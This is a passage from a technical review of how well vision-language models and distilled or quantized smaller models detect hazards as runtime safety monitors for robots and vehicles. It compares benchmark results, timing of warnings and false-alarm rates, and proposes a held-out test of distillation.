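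None of the 96 recognized more than 1.06% of the unsafe frames, or about 15 out of 1,419. Qwen had the highest accuracy, between 71.7% and 73.4% with images alone. But 71.6% of all frames were safe, so a program that always answered "safe" would have done almost as well. It would also have beaten InternVL and LLaVA in every setting.

The near-zero figure somewhat overstates the failure. The prompt reserved "unsafe" for contact, extreme proximity or a collision that the robot can no longer avoid. A TIAGo rolling slowly past a wall 30 cm away is labeled unsafe, but a careful reader of the prompt might well call it "potentially unsafe". A monitor that gave this milder answer could still slow the robot down. Farooq and colleagues also suggest that blur and blocked views make the last moments before contact hard to interpret.

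### What odometry and LiDAR added

The effect of the sensor text is clearest for Qwen with 32 frames. The second row's figure for safe frames is calculated from the other published rates.

| Input | Safe frames passed | Potentially unsafe frames recognized | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 91.7% | 30.9% | 73.2% |
| Images, odometry and LiDAR | about 84.5% | 50.4% | 72.8% |

With the sensor text, Qwen recognized many more of the potentially unsafe frames but also wrongly flagged nearly twice as many safe ones. Balanced accuracy between these two classes rose from 0.61 to 0.67, so the model became better at telling them apart and didn't just warn more often.

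This gain may come from only a few recordings. When Farooq and colleagues compared the two inputs recording by recording, Qwen's score averaged over the three classes did not differ significantly at any history length. For InternVL, adding the sensor text lowered accuracy at some short histories and raised it at several longer ones. For LLaVA, every significant difference favored images alone.

The sensor data helped surprisingly little, given that the TIAGo labels come directly from the front laser scanner. One line of code comparing the scanner's shortest reading with 0.35 m would reproduce those labels exactly, so a VLM is a poor replacement for it on this kind of hazard. The prompt gave obstacle distances but not the cutoff, yet even a rough guess at the cutoff should have caught far more than 1% of the unsafe frames.

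### How early the warnings came

A monitor can miss the moment of danger and still be useful if it warns beforehand. Farooq and colleagues therefore counted an answer of "potentially unsafe" as a warning and checked its timing against 86 unsafe events. A warning must leave the robot enough time to stop:

$$T_{\text{required}} = T_{\text{reaction}} + \frac{v}{|a|} + T_{\text{margin}}$$

Here $v$ is the robot's speed and $|a|$ its braking deceleration. A warning was well timed if it came between $T_{\text{required}}$ and $T_{\text{required}} + A$ seconds before the event. For example, a hypothetical robot that travels at 1 m/s and brakes at 1 m/s², with half a second each for reaction and margin, needs 2 s of warning. If $A$ is 5 s, a warning between 2 and 7 s before the event counts as well timed.

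The researchers tested 24 settings of InternVL and Qwen, which they had chosen for their classification results before looking at any warnings. The table gives the outcomes for five of them with $A = 5$ s, the most generous value.

| Model and input | Frames | Well timed | Too early | Too late | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL, images | 2 | 19 | 49 | 11 | 7 |
| InternVL, images | 6 | 18 | 51 | 15 | 2 |
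| InternVL, images and sensors | 30 | 17 | 51 | 16 | 2 |
| Qwen, images and sensors | 6 | 15 | 51 | 12 | 8 |
| Qwen, images and sensors | 32 | 14 | 42 | 10 | 20 |

InternVL warned before as many as 84 of the 86 events, but no setting gave a well-timed warning for more than 19. For more than half of the events, the two-frame setting's warning came more than five seconds before the robot needed it. With $A = 1$ s, only 9 of its warnings were well timed.

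Catching 84 of 86 events is weak evidence of a good monitor by itself, since one that always answered "potentially unsafe" would catch all 86. InternVL tended to over-warn. With six frames its accuracy was 54%, so it mislabeled at least 24% of the safe frames. Qwen with 32 frames and sensor text mislabeled about 15% of the safe frames and missed 20 events. The model with the best coverage also tended to warn more often. Frequent warnings could similarly help the driving monitor in CARLA, which needed only one alarm per interval.

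However, a warning ten seconds before a near-contact could have been correct when the model gave it, because about half of CrowdBot's frames were potentially unsafe by the distance rule. Such an early warning would help a robot that slowed down and stayed slow, but a robot that stopped at every warning would hardly move through a crowd.

Filtering the warnings by confidence would not help with InternVL. In the six-frame setting with images, its confidence had almost no correlation with whether it was right (−0.06). With 26 or more images, it was less confident when it was right, with correlations near −0.5. Qwen's confidence was more informative, with correlations of about 0.2 to 0.35. Farooq and colleagues ran everything offline and reported no response times, so the assumed reaction time would also have to cover the model's delay.

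### Reacting to oddness

The models may give so many early warnings because they mistake oddness for danger, as Indukuri and colleagues concluded from their generated images. Those images aren't views from a robot, and distance and motion hardly matter in them, so the danger they show depends mostly on what the scene means.

The table compares three versions of the researchers' prompt, which contains definitions of "hazard" and "anomaly" and a separate question about each. The false positive rates are calculated from the published precision, assuming the four classes have equal numbers of images, as the researchers arranged.

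| Model | Hazard TPR / FPR, no examples | Four examples | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.89 / 0.27 | 0.88 / 0.19 | 0.96 / 0.36 |
| GPT 4.1 | 0.95 / 0.43 | 0.90 / 0.23 | 0.97 / 0.40 |
| Ministral 14B | 0.93 / 0.44 | 0.83 / 0.28 | 0.99 / 0.66 |
| Ministral 3B | 0.94 / 0.63 | 0.79 / 0.26 | 0.98 / 0.63 |

All four models, including the one with three billion parameters, found nearly every hazard but raised many false alarms. Giving the models examples reduced the false alarms considerably. Step-by-step reasoning did not, and it greatly increased them for Ministral 14B, although it had cut GPT-3.5's false alarms nearly in half in the air taxi scenes. The prompt's wording may explain the difference, because the first reasoning step was to identify any element that could cause immediate harm, and almost every scene contains one.

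The models still confused anomalies with hazards when the two questions were separated. Even the best setting, Gemini 3 Flash with four examples, got 23% of all labels wrong, compared with 50% for random guessing. It got about 31% of the anomaly labels wrong and about 16% of the hazard labels. The people who labeled the images also disagreed more about anomalies than about hazards, so part of this error comes from "anomaly" being a vague concept.

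The best evidence for separating anomalies from hazards is still the second image set, where the new prompt outperformed the older one, which asked only about danger ($p = 0.0022$). Separation may help because "anomalous but not hazardous" gives the model a harmless category for a scene that looks strange. But the two prompts also differ in wording, and nobody tested the new definitions in a prompt with a single question, so the definitions may explain the improvement instead.

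### Judging how near a person is

Rudas and Kuzmenko (2026) also study distance in *Can Vision-Language Models Assess Proxemic Risk from Egocentric Robot Images?*, but they use single images. They sorted 1,243 indoor and outdoor pictures from a mobile robot's camera by hand into four levels of danger, according to how close people were. The highest level means a collision or discomfort is unavoidable unless the robot acts at once. They tested three open models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, using three increasingly detailed prompts.

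| Model, without tuning | Accuracy | Share of high-danger images recognized |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-4B | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B | 0.29 | 0.02 |
| Random guessing | 0.25 | 0.25 |

All three were only slightly better than random guessing. They were probably worse than a program that always answered "moderate", the most common level, which would be right about 33% of the time on the full set. Qwen recognized 40% of the high-danger images, while the other two recognized almost none.

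Fine-tuning barely helped. Rudas and Kuzmenko trained small add-on weights on 200 images, 50 for each danger level, and the combined score for all levels improved by less than 0.03. One tuned version of Qwen, given the most detailed prompt, recognized 79% of the high-danger images, but its precision was very low and it did poorly on the other levels. Rudas and Kuzmenko suspect that 200 images were too few, which seems likely.

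Rudas and Kuzmenko also had the models draw a box around the person concerned. Qwen's boxes overlapped the correct ones about equally well whether it recognized the high danger (0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1) or missed it (0.46). They take this as a warning that a correct label doesn't prove that the model looked at the right person. The similar scores also suggest that when Qwen missed a danger, it had usually found the person but misjudged how near they were. The other two models could hardly locate anyone.

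All the models tested were very small, so the results can't show whether distance is difficult for VLMs in general or only for those that fit easily on a robot.

### The next second of a robot arm

In *WAtcher*, Shan, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested large models, including some of the newest. Their controller for robot arms proposes a short sequence of movements, predicts the resulting video frames, and passes both to a risk detector called Safe-Guard. If the detector rates the movement as too risky, the arm retreats. To compare Safe-Guard with general models, they wrote 300 questions, each with the camera views, the state of the arm and a planned movement of about one second. The model has to judge whether the movement would cause a collision, a dropped object, or a danger such as a knife touching a hand. In the 2023 robot-arm test, by contrast, the LLM was not given the arm's planned movement.

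The correct answers come from simulating each of the 300 movements, 100 of which are hazardous. Ten multimodal models answered without examples. The table gives balanced accuracy in percent for the four models named in the main results, and for detectors that do not rely on a general model's zero-shot judgment. The last column covers four tasks absent from the detectors' training.

| Detector | 300 questions | Unseen tasks |
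|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, untuned | 63.3 | not tested |
| Gemini 4 Argon, untuned | 70.0 | not tested |
| GPT-6-Astra, untuned | 72.5 | not tested |
| GPT-6.1-Sol, untuned | 73.0 | not tested |
| Collision check with exact geometry | 75.3 | not tested |
| Small network, no images | 78.7 | 60.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, fine-tuned | 86.8 | 69.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, fine-tuned | 91.1 | 73.7 |
| Safe-Guard | 94.2 | 75.9 |

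With 300 questions, each untuned model's score is uncertain by about five points either way, so the top three are practically tied. All of them did clearly better than random guessing, but worse than a small trained network that received only the arm's state and its planned movement. A fine-tuned model with two billion parameters beat every untuned frontier model by at least 13 points, so training on the right data mattered far more than size in this test.

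The comparison favors the trained detectors, though. They were trained on about 25,000 labeled movements that the same automated process had generated by disturbing correct ones, so they could have learned how that process makes a movement dangerous. Shan and colleagues guarded against simple versions of this, for instance by including 101 pairs of questions with the same starting state but different movements. But on unseen tasks even Safe-Guard fell to 75.9. The untuned models weren't tested on those tasks, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but much of the 21-point gap on the 300 questions probably reflects familiarity with the tasks.

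The untuned models also received less information. Their prompts gave the planned movement as numbers and explained what each number meant, but included no drawing of the path and no rules about what counts as a hazard. With richer inputs and one example per category, the best untuned model reached 81.0%, so at least eight points of the shortfall came from the prompt.

The models did well when the commands revealed the hazard, but mostly missed collisions between two arms when the plan gave their joint angles. Spotting such a collision requires working out the geometry of where each arm will be, which a few lines of code can do exactly. On questions about a knife and a hand, the models' answers depended mostly on the knife and little on where the hand was.

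Safe-Guard has 1.7 million parameters and adds 32 ms to each decision. A separate video model, with 0.8 billion parameters and distilled from a larger video generator, predicts the outcome for it. The predicted frames added 4.8 points over the current camera views alone, and 7.9 points for dropped or slipping objects. Shan and colleagues explain that a slip is visible only in the outcome, while contact can often be inferred from the planned position.

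### Household accidents on video

The timing of a warning is hard to judge when a movement lasts only one second. *HomeSafe-Bench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses 438 longer videos of household robots about to cause an accident, such as knocking over a chair. Some come from a physics simulator and the rest from a video generator. People marked when the robot's movement first turned toward the danger, when harm became very likely, and when it happened. The best time for a warning is between the first mark and 0.2 s before the second.

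The models watched each video in two-second windows and answered either "Safe" or with the time of the danger.

| Model | Flagged at any time | Before the movement turned dangerous | At the best time | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 97% | 54% | 22% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 94% | 67% | 15% | 10% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 89% | 47% | 18% | 17% |
| GPT-5.1 | 75% | 38% | 14% | 29% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 51% | 11% | 7% | 55% |

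(The first and last columns add up to more than 100%, presumably because alarms after the end of an accident count as missed.)

As with the ground robots, the models that detected the most hazards were also the ones that warned too soon. InternVL's 97% score is hard to interpret because every video ends in a hazard. Without safe clips, Pu and colleagues can't give a false positive rate, and a program that raised an alarm at the start of every video would score 100%. Premature alarms are the closest substitute, but they don't entirely reflect model error, since two annotators differed by 1.1 s on average about when the movement became dangerous.

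An open 8-billion-parameter model outscored GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, but it may not outscore their successors.

Pu and colleagues also built HD-Guard, in which a 9-billion-parameter model screens the video continuously and passes doubtful cases to a 30-billion-parameter model. HD-Guard warned prematurely in 25% of videos and at the best time in 15%, with a delay of 3.1 s. The screening model alone had almost the same delay but warned prematurely in 45%. The larger model seems to help by rejecting false alarms, though HD-Guard also missed slightly more hazards than the screening model alone.

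A model that detects a danger may still not react sensibly to it. *Beyond Behaviour* (2026) used scenes from HomeSafe-Bench and another set to test three models that control robots directly. Activity in the models' vision and language parts became more unusual as the harm approached, although ordinary changes in the image accounted for much of this. Two of the models still mostly began by moving toward the danger, and the third moved in all directions about equally often on the HomeSafe-Bench scenes.

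### Does the distinction hold?

These tests seem to show that general models recognize dangers that depend on what a scene means, such as fires and weapons, but fail on those that depend on distance, contact and motion. GPT-4.1 scored 0.96 on fires in the harbor test, while the small models tested here could barely tell a near person from a distant one.

Part of that contrast arises because large models were tested on meaning and small ones on distance. The robot-arm questions avoid this problem because frontier models were tested on them too, and also struggled. But those models scored well above chance, improved with better inputs and handled the hazards that were explicit in the commands, so they can detect some dangers that come from motion.

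Some results contradict the division. In one HomeSafe-Bench video, a robot puts a sealed plastic container into a microwave. GPT-5.1 identified both objects, but its output praised the robot for placing the container gently and called the scene safe. The danger came entirely from heating a sealed container, not from the robot's movement. Among the hazards that Pu and colleagues classed as hidden or still to develop, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model identified the objects but failed to predict the harm in 45.6% of cases. The boat's models also often failed to interpret a diver flag, which matters only because of what it means.

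HD-Guard caught the microwave hazard, but its prompt for the larger model contains the rule that a sealed container plus a microwave means danger, so its success shows only that the model can apply a rule it is given. The stop came at 5.8 s, almost two seconds after the marked point of no return. Pu and colleagues argue that the accident was probably still preventable because such hazards develop slowly.

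A different division fits the results better, but it was drawn after seeing them and nobody has tested it. The models are good at recognizing objects that are dangerous in themselves, such as a knife, and worse at recognizing danger that depends on how things relate, such as how close the knife is to a hand. The container and the microwave are each harmless on their own, as are the truck and the traffic lights, so the model has to recognize the problem from their combination. This division would also explain the premature warnings, since a model that reacts to the knife will do so long before the arm moves.

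Some of the cases that the models miss depend on a relation other than distance, so a distance sensor can't cover them all. In 400 simulated trials with robot arms, Shan and colleagues gave the controller a collision check based on exact geometry. The number of trials with a dangerous contact fell from 52 to 11, but the number with a dropped or slipping object fell only from 56 to 49. Safe-Guard, which had learned from recorded slips and falls, reduced the second number to 25.

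## Training small models on the judgements of large ones

Safe-Guard and the fine-tuned Qwen models that outscored the frontier models in the robot-arm test learned from simulated outcomes. A physics simulator can determine whether a cup falls, but not whether a street scene is strange. For that, engineers can use distillation, which trains a small model (the student) on a large model's answers (the teacher's). This would be the most direct way to put a large model's ability to recognize danger on a robot's own computer, if the small model retains that ability. The small and fast models in earlier sections don't show whether it would, since MPNet did not learn from any of the models it was compared with, and the training of the fast models in the harbor test is undisclosed.

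### Three ways to copy a model

The classic method matches probabilities. A model gives each possible answer $i$ a score $z_i$ and converts the scores to probabilities:

$$p_i(T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The temperature $T$ is normally 1, and a higher value brings the probabilities closer together. Suppose a teacher scores a truck carrying traffic lights as 1 for "normal", 2 for "odd but harmless" and 4 for "hazard". At $T = 1$ the probabilities are 0.04, 0.11 and 0.84. At $T = 2$ they are 0.14, 0.23 and 0.63. The probabilities show that "odd but harmless" was the next best answer, which the label "hazard" alone would not.

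Yaghoubi Araghi, Pilevar and Lin (2026), in *Recti-Q*, give the usual loss, which training makes as small as possible. With $q$ for the teacher's probabilities, $p$ for the student's and $y$ for the correct answer, it is

$$L = -\log p_y(1) + \lambda T^2 \sum_i q_i(T) \log \frac{q_i(T)}{p_i(T)}$$

The first term is the ordinary training loss on the correct answer. The sum, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero only when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. The weight $\lambda$ sets the teacher's influence, and the factor $T^2$ keeps that influence roughly constant when engineers change the temperature.

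This method needs the teacher's scores, which companies often don't provide for their closed models. Imitating written answers needs only text. The student learns to predict each token $y_t$ of the teacher's answer from the input $x$ and the tokens before it:

$$L = -\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

During this training the student continues the teacher's text, but in use it continues its own, so an early mistake can lead to text unlike its training data. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write answers that the teacher corrects. *MOPDA* (2026) uses a version of this method to train a model that finds defects in factory products, and reports better judgements than comparable models on five benchmarks.

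In the simplest method, the teacher labels each image as normal or anomalous, and the student trains on these labels as it would on human labels. Each label carries little information, but people can easily check and correct it.

### What a student learns about scenes it never saw

All three losses are sums over the training examples, so they don't directly constrain the student's output on scenes unlike any of those examples. That output depends on how the student generalizes and on its own pretraining.

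The methods differ in how much information they give the student to generalize from. A student given only the label "anomalous" for a truck carrying traffic lights could learn that trucks with colorful cargo are anomalous. Probabilities also show how likely the large model rated the other answers, but only those on the list. A written reason such as "the lights are cargo and do not control traffic" explains why the scene is anomalous, and similar reasoning applies to the stop sign on a billboard. Written reasons therefore seem the most likely to help with new situations, although a student can also learn to write such sentences while making little use of the image.

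Distillation can also damage abilities that the student already had. *Simple yet Effective Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation from Vision-Language Models via Dual-Head Optimization* (2025) distills a large CLIP model into a smaller one with 86 million parameters, using the standard ImageNet photographs and correct labels for 1% of them. The table compares the smaller model's accuracy before and after distillation.

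| Test images | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 66.7% | 78.7% |
| A newer set collected in a similar way | 60.8% | 70.1% |
| Sketches | 46.2% | 48.0% |
| Paintings, toys and other renditions | 74.0% | 70.9% |
| Photographs selected for being difficult | 47.0% | 41.1% |

The student gained 12 points on the images it had trained for and lost almost six on the difficult ones. In *Leveraging Vision-Language Models for Improving Domain Generalization in Image Classification* (2023), distillation on a small set of task images improved accuracy on similar images but barely changed it on different ones. Neither result concerns hazards, but a runtime monitor matters most on unusual images, where these students gained least or got worse.

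### Four layers of a street scene

Brusnicki, Pop and colleagues (2025), in *SAVANT*, applied label-based training to real driving photographs. They began with a large model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, and a structured prompt. In four separate queries, Gemini describes four layers of the scene:

- the street, including its surface and lane markings
- infrastructure, such as signs, signals and barriers
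- movable objects, such as vehicles and pedestrians
- the environment, meaning weather, light and visibility

A fifth query gives Gemini the image again with all four descriptions. Gemini then checks for anomalies within and between layers before giving a verdict. The traffic lights on the truck are a conflict between layers because infrastructure appears as the cargo of a movable object. The project's web page, *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?*, includes the prompts, whose closing questions closely resemble those of the 2023 driving test.

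The test images are half anomalous and half normal, so plain accuracy equals balanced accuracy, and the false positive rates below can be calculated from the published figures.

| Model and method | TPR | FPR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, one query without layers | 0.62 | 0.16 | 0.73 |
| Gemini, layers in one query | 0.94 | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| Gemini, layers in five queries | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.85 |
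| Gemini, five queries, optimized wording | 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, untuned | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, fine-tuned | 0.91 | 0.03 | 0.94 |

Asking about the layers in a single query made Gemini flag many more scenes, both anomalous and normal. The separate descriptions and optimized wording removed most of the extra false alarms. The best version has a TPR of 89.6% and an accuracy of 88.0%, up from 73%.

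The same prompts barely helped small models. With optimized layers, the score of the untuned seven-billion-parameter Qwen rose only from 0.55 to 0.60, and with the layers in one query it fell to 0.45, slightly worse than guessing. Brusnicki and colleagues therefore fine-tuned Qwen to output the verdict directly from the image. The fine-tuned model reached a TPR of 90.8% and an accuracy of 93.8%, better than any large model they tested.

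The tuned model is also fast, taking 0.08 s per image against 17.8 s for Gemini's five queries. It is fast because it writes only two tokens, leaving out an explanation that an operator might have wanted. The untuned Qwen has the same number of parameters but wrote 105 tokens on average and took 1.74 s. A second version, tuned to describe the layers before judging them, wrote 788 tokens, took 13.85 s and reached an accuracy of only 0.84.

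### Who labeled the training images

Brusnicki and colleagues fine-tuned their model on labels that Gemini had drafted and people had corrected, so the training was only partly distillation. Gemini drafted a description and a verdict for all 9,640 images in CODA, a public collection of unusual road situations. Two people then reviewed and corrected 5,078 of the drafts. Of these images, 1,020 were set aside for testing and the other 4,058 were used for fine-tuning, though the tuned model's download page, Brusnicki's *SAVANT Direct Anomaly Classifier (LoRA Adapter)*, lists 4,055 training images. The paper's abstract mentions more than 9,640 automatically labeled images next to the tuned model's scores, which suggests that the model learned from Gemini's labels alone.

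The reviewers' corrections probably explain why the student did better than its teacher. A student that copied Gemini perfectly would have copied its errors and scored 0.88. A student can also average out some of its teacher's random errors, so the corrections may not account for the whole difference. If the drafts were about as accurate as Gemini's best test result, the reviewers changed roughly one label in eight. Brusnicki and colleagues do not report results for a second Qwen trained on the uncorrected drafts, which would have shown how much the corrections helped.

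The comparison with other commercial models is also uneven. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.85 and GPT-5 scored 0.83, but each received one query without the layers, and no examples of how the reviewers separated anomalous images from normal ones. The reviewers' threshold is hard to guess because they classed 61% of the images as anomalous, far more than a driver would consider strange on an ordinary trip. Some of Qwen's rise from 0.55 to 0.94 probably came from learning this dataset's definition of an anomaly.

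### Retained awareness or a good specialist

The test images come from the same reviewed pool as the training images, and Brusnicki and colleagues did not hold out any type of anomaly, so the student had most likely seen other examples of the kinds of anomaly in CODA. The test would be even easier if neighboring frames from one drive were in both the training and test sets.

In an analysis by layer, the tuned model missed fewer than 10% of anomalies in most combinations of layers, while the untuned one missed more than 30% in most single layers. But all four layers were in the training data, so the analysis shows that the training worked across the layers, not that it carried over to anything new. Brusnicki notes on the download page that nobody has evaluated the model on other driving data.

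SAVANT is therefore good evidence that this kind of training can produce a specialist. It doesn't show whether the student gained any of Gemini's ability to recognize anomalies that no one had labeled. The student may well have some of that ability, since Qwen was already pretrained, but the training could also have weakened it, as it did for the CLIP student on difficult photographs.

A specialist can still be valuable to a company whose vehicles keep meeting the same kinds of trouble. Even so, the published precision of 97% depends on half of the images being anomalous. If only one frame in a thousand were, about 3% of the alarms would be correct:

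$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.908}{0.001 \times 0.908 + 0.999 \times 0.032} \approx 0.03$$

### A small student of a 13-billion-parameter teacher

In SAVANT, the reviewers' influence is mixed with the teacher's. *BOLT* (Ni, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) trained students directly on a teacher's probabilities, so its results show more clearly what a teacher adds. Its test, Robo2VLM-1, consists of multiple-choice questions about images from robots rather than images of hazards.

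The student was Qwen2-VL-2B, with two billion parameters. Ordinary probability matching works token by token, which also trains the student to reproduce the wording around the answer. Ni and colleagues instead add up the log-probabilities of the tokens in each answer option $k$, which gives the option a score:

$$s(k) = \sum_t \log p\left(a^{(k)}_t \mid x,\, a^{(k)}_1, \dots, a^{(k)}_{t-1}\right)$$

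Here $x$ is the image and question, and $a^{(k)}_t$ is the $t$-th token of option $k$. They convert these scores to probabilities over the options and train the student to match the teacher's probabilities, so that it learns how the teacher ranks the possible answers. A second loss term trains the student on the correct answer.

| Teacher | Teacher's accuracy | Student, matching tokens | Student, matching options |
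|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 21.58% | 33.91% | 38.53% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | not listed | 36.21% | 40.52% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 36.74% | 37.58% | 42.89% |

The student scored 28.66% without training and 42.89% after learning from the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA, six points more than its teacher. But the teachers worked zero-shot, while the student trained on questions from the same benchmark with the correct answers.

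The 7-billion-parameter LLaVA was less accurate than the untrained student, yet the student improved by ten points after learning from it. Most of that gain must have come from the correct answers and from practice with the question format. The teacher still made a difference, because the larger LLaVA's student did 4.4 points better than the smaller one's. The main comparison doesn't include a student trained on the correct answers alone, so the teacher's exact contribution to the gain is unknown.

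The distilled student uses 3.0 GB of memory, compared with 26.9 GB for the teacher. Most of this reduction comes from Ni and colleagues' choice of a small student model, which needed 5.1 GB before training. The further drop to 3.0 GB probably comes from storing its weights in four bits. Distillation improved the student's accuracy but did not reduce its memory use.

The distilled student model is small but not fast. It took 7.45 s per question on the researchers' hardware, compared with 22.30 s for the teacher. AESOP's simulated drone could tolerate a delay of only 1.5 s. Ni and colleagues consider their system suitable for high-level perception and planning, and leave strict real-time control to future work.

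Distillation also reduced the share of confident mistakes, from 4.18% for the untrained student to 0.27%. This matters for monitoring when a robot passes only doubtful cases to a larger model, because it would never pass on a mistake that its small model made with high confidence. Ni and colleagues tested on a single benchmark, so it is unclear whether the lower confidence extends to unfamiliar scenes.

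### Small hazard models without a teacher's judgement

Several small hazard models were made with the help of a large model but not trained on its judgements. *HazardNet* (Abu Tami, Elhenawy and Ashqar, 2025) fine-tuned Qwen2-VL-2B on about 85,000 questions and answers written by GPT-4o. GPT-4o based them on DRAMA, a set of some 17,000 driving scenes in which people had already noted whether there was a risk and what the driver should do. Because GPT-4o only put these human judgements into words, HazardNet is fine-tuned but not distilled in the sense used in this section.

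Its main result is also weaker than it seems. HazardNet scored 88.57% at judging whether a scene contains a risk, compared with 89.52% for GPT-4o and 10.48% for the untuned Qwen. The text gives the comparison model as the smaller GPT-4o mini, but the results list GPT-4o. Abu Tami and colleagues don't publish the underlying counts, but the counts below reproduce every published risk score exactly if the precision and recall headings are swapped and the scores are averages weighted by class size.

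| Model | Common answer, correct | Rare answer, correct | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93 of 94 | 1 of 11 | 0.54 |
| HazardNet | 93 of 94 | 0 of 11 | 0.49 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B, untuned | 0 of 94 | 11 of 11 | 0.50 |

On this reading, the untuned model always gave the rare answer, presumably "no risk", and fine-tuning made it give the common one nearly every time. Neither version could tell risky scenes from safe ones. GPT-4o could hardly do so either, and always giving the common answer would have matched its accuracy.

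Training improved HazardNet's answers to the other questions. Its accuracy in naming the road user concerned rose from 12% to 42%, compared with 61% for GPT-4o. Its accuracy on the suggested action rose from 14% to 43%, compared with 41% for GPT-4o. Abu Tami and colleagues present the model as suitable for real-time use but report no response times.

*INSIGHT* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also fine-tuned a Qwen2-VL model without a teacher model, using 1,000 driving images on which people had marked a hazard and written the reason.

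Adil, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Integration of Object Detection and Small VLMs for Construction Safety Hazard Identification*, tested six VLMs with one to four billion parameters on 1,833 images of building sites, without distillation or fine-tuning. They asked the models about four kinds of hazard: missing protective equipment, falls, being caught between or struck by machinery, and unsafe surroundings. In one version, a separately trained object detector first located the workers and machines, and the prompt listed their positions.

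The detector's list raised the F1 score of the best model, Gemma-3 4B, from 34.5% to 50.6%. Its precision rose from 24.5% to 60.1%, but its true positive rate (TPR), the share of hazards it caught, fell from 57.0% to 43.7%. Adil and colleagues attribute the drop to the list, which draws the model's attention to the detected objects. The list wouldn't include hazards such as exposed wiring or an open trench.

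This study used a large model's judgement for evaluation. GPT-4o drafted the correct labels and one trained annotator revised them, so the scores partly measure agreement with GPT-4o. The timings again show that small models can be slow. Gemma-3 4B processed 0.42 images a second with the detector's list, and a model with a quarter of its parameters processed only 0.48.

### Compressing a model after training

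Quantization (storing the weights in fewer bits) can also make a large model fit on a robot, without a student model. On familiar inputs, the compressed model often performs nearly as well as the original. *EdgeVLN* (2026) halves a robot navigation model from 16.06 to 7.94 GB, and the model's success rate falls only from 57.69% to 57.31%. With two-bit weights, the rate drops to 46.00%.

Quantization can reduce accuracy more on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones. Yaghoubi Araghi and colleagues tested image classifiers before and after four-bit quantization. A small vision transformer, DeiT-small, scored 96.38% both times on picture styles it had trained on, but fell from 68.59% to 64.57% on sketches, a style absent from its training. On ImageNet, it lost 0.9 points on clean photographs and 5.6 on photographs with a severe change of contrast. These are among the worst cases they report,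 and the loss was often smaller, but an engineer who tested only familiar images would have seen almost none. *ActQuant* (2026) warns that quantized models that control robots can likewise fail in subtly different ways when inputs drift from the data used to set up the compression.

There is little evidence on how compression affects hazard detection itself. The clearest case is Runwal and colleagues' driving monitor, whose recall fell to 10.6% in one four-bit format. *Silent Alarm* (2026) proposes a way to compare how language models represent danger internally before and after quantization, but it covers text, not a robot's camera view. No study seems to have compared one VLM at several levels of compression on common and rare robot hazards separately.

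Quantization doesn't reliably make a model faster either. In *LoopQ* (2026), four-bit versions of robot control models used a third to half as much memory as the 16-bit originals and succeeded at their tasks as often. But on a Jetson AGX Thor, a computer built for robots, every four-bit version ran slower than the original. The models were 1.13 to 1.42 times slower when the software converted the weights back to higher precision before calculating, and up to 1.9 times slower when it calculated with eight-bit integers. On another processor, the NVIDIA L4, the same eight-bit method made them up to 14% faster.

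### A test that would settle the matter

No published study appears to have compared a teacher model with its student on types of robot hazard that were excluded from distillation. The closest match is in image classification, where *Distilling Large Vision-Language Model with Out-of-Distribution Generalizability* (2023) distills a large CLIP model into a much smaller image network and tests the smaller network on object classes that were absent from distillation. Students did substantially better on those classes when they imitated the arrangement of the teacher's embeddings more closely, and when the class names came with more detailed descriptions. This suggests that a student can learn more than the answers it was trained on, depending on what it is trained to imitate. But recognizing a new class of object is a better-defined task than recognizing that familiar objects form a dangerous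 combination.

The detectors trained for the robot-arm test did much worse on unseen tasks, which suggests that small models trained on a large model's judgements may also do worse on unseen kinds of hazard. But those detectors had no teacher model, and they were tested on new tasks, not new kinds of hazard, so a direct test is still missing.

That test would be fairly simple to run:

1. Sort the anomalies into types by what makes them dangerous, such as signs that are only pictures, signals carried as cargo, or people directing traffic by hand.
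2. Remove every example of one type from the training images, including near-duplicates and written reasons that mention it.
3. Distill the student on the rest. Train a second copy on human labels for the same images, and a third with the missing type put back.
4. Set each model's threshold so that all have the same FPR on normal images, and measure the TPR on the missing type for the teacher, the three trained students and the untrained student.
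5. Repeat for every type, and run the quantized versions through the same images.

The untrained student is essential, because it may already recognize the missing type from its own pretraining. The share of the teacher's advantage that distillation passes on is then

$$R = \frac{\text{TPR}_{\text{distilled}} - \text{TPR}_{\text{untrained}}}{\text{TPR}_{\text{teacher}} - \text{TPR}_{\text{untrained}}}$$

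Suppose the teacher catches 90% of the missing type, the untrained student 50% and the distilled student 70%. Then $R = 0.5$, so the student gained half of the teacher's advantage. A value near zero would mean that the student had improved only on the types it trained on, and a negative value would mean that training had made it worse at detecting the missing type. If the copy trained on human labels did equally well, the improvement would be due to the images rather than the teacher. With 300 images of a type, a TPR of 0.8 would have an uncertainty of about ±0.05, which is small enough to detect a large loss.

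Brusnicki and colleagues already have the data for a rough version of this experiment. They could remove all infrastructure anomalies from SAVANT's training images, fine-tune Qwen again and test it on only those anomalies. Dividing anomalies by layer is coarse, and the training labels would still mix Gemini's judgements with the reviewers' corrections. But the experiment would need little compute, since the original training took three passes over about 4,000 images on four consumer graphics cards.

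## Delivery robots watched by a model in the cloud

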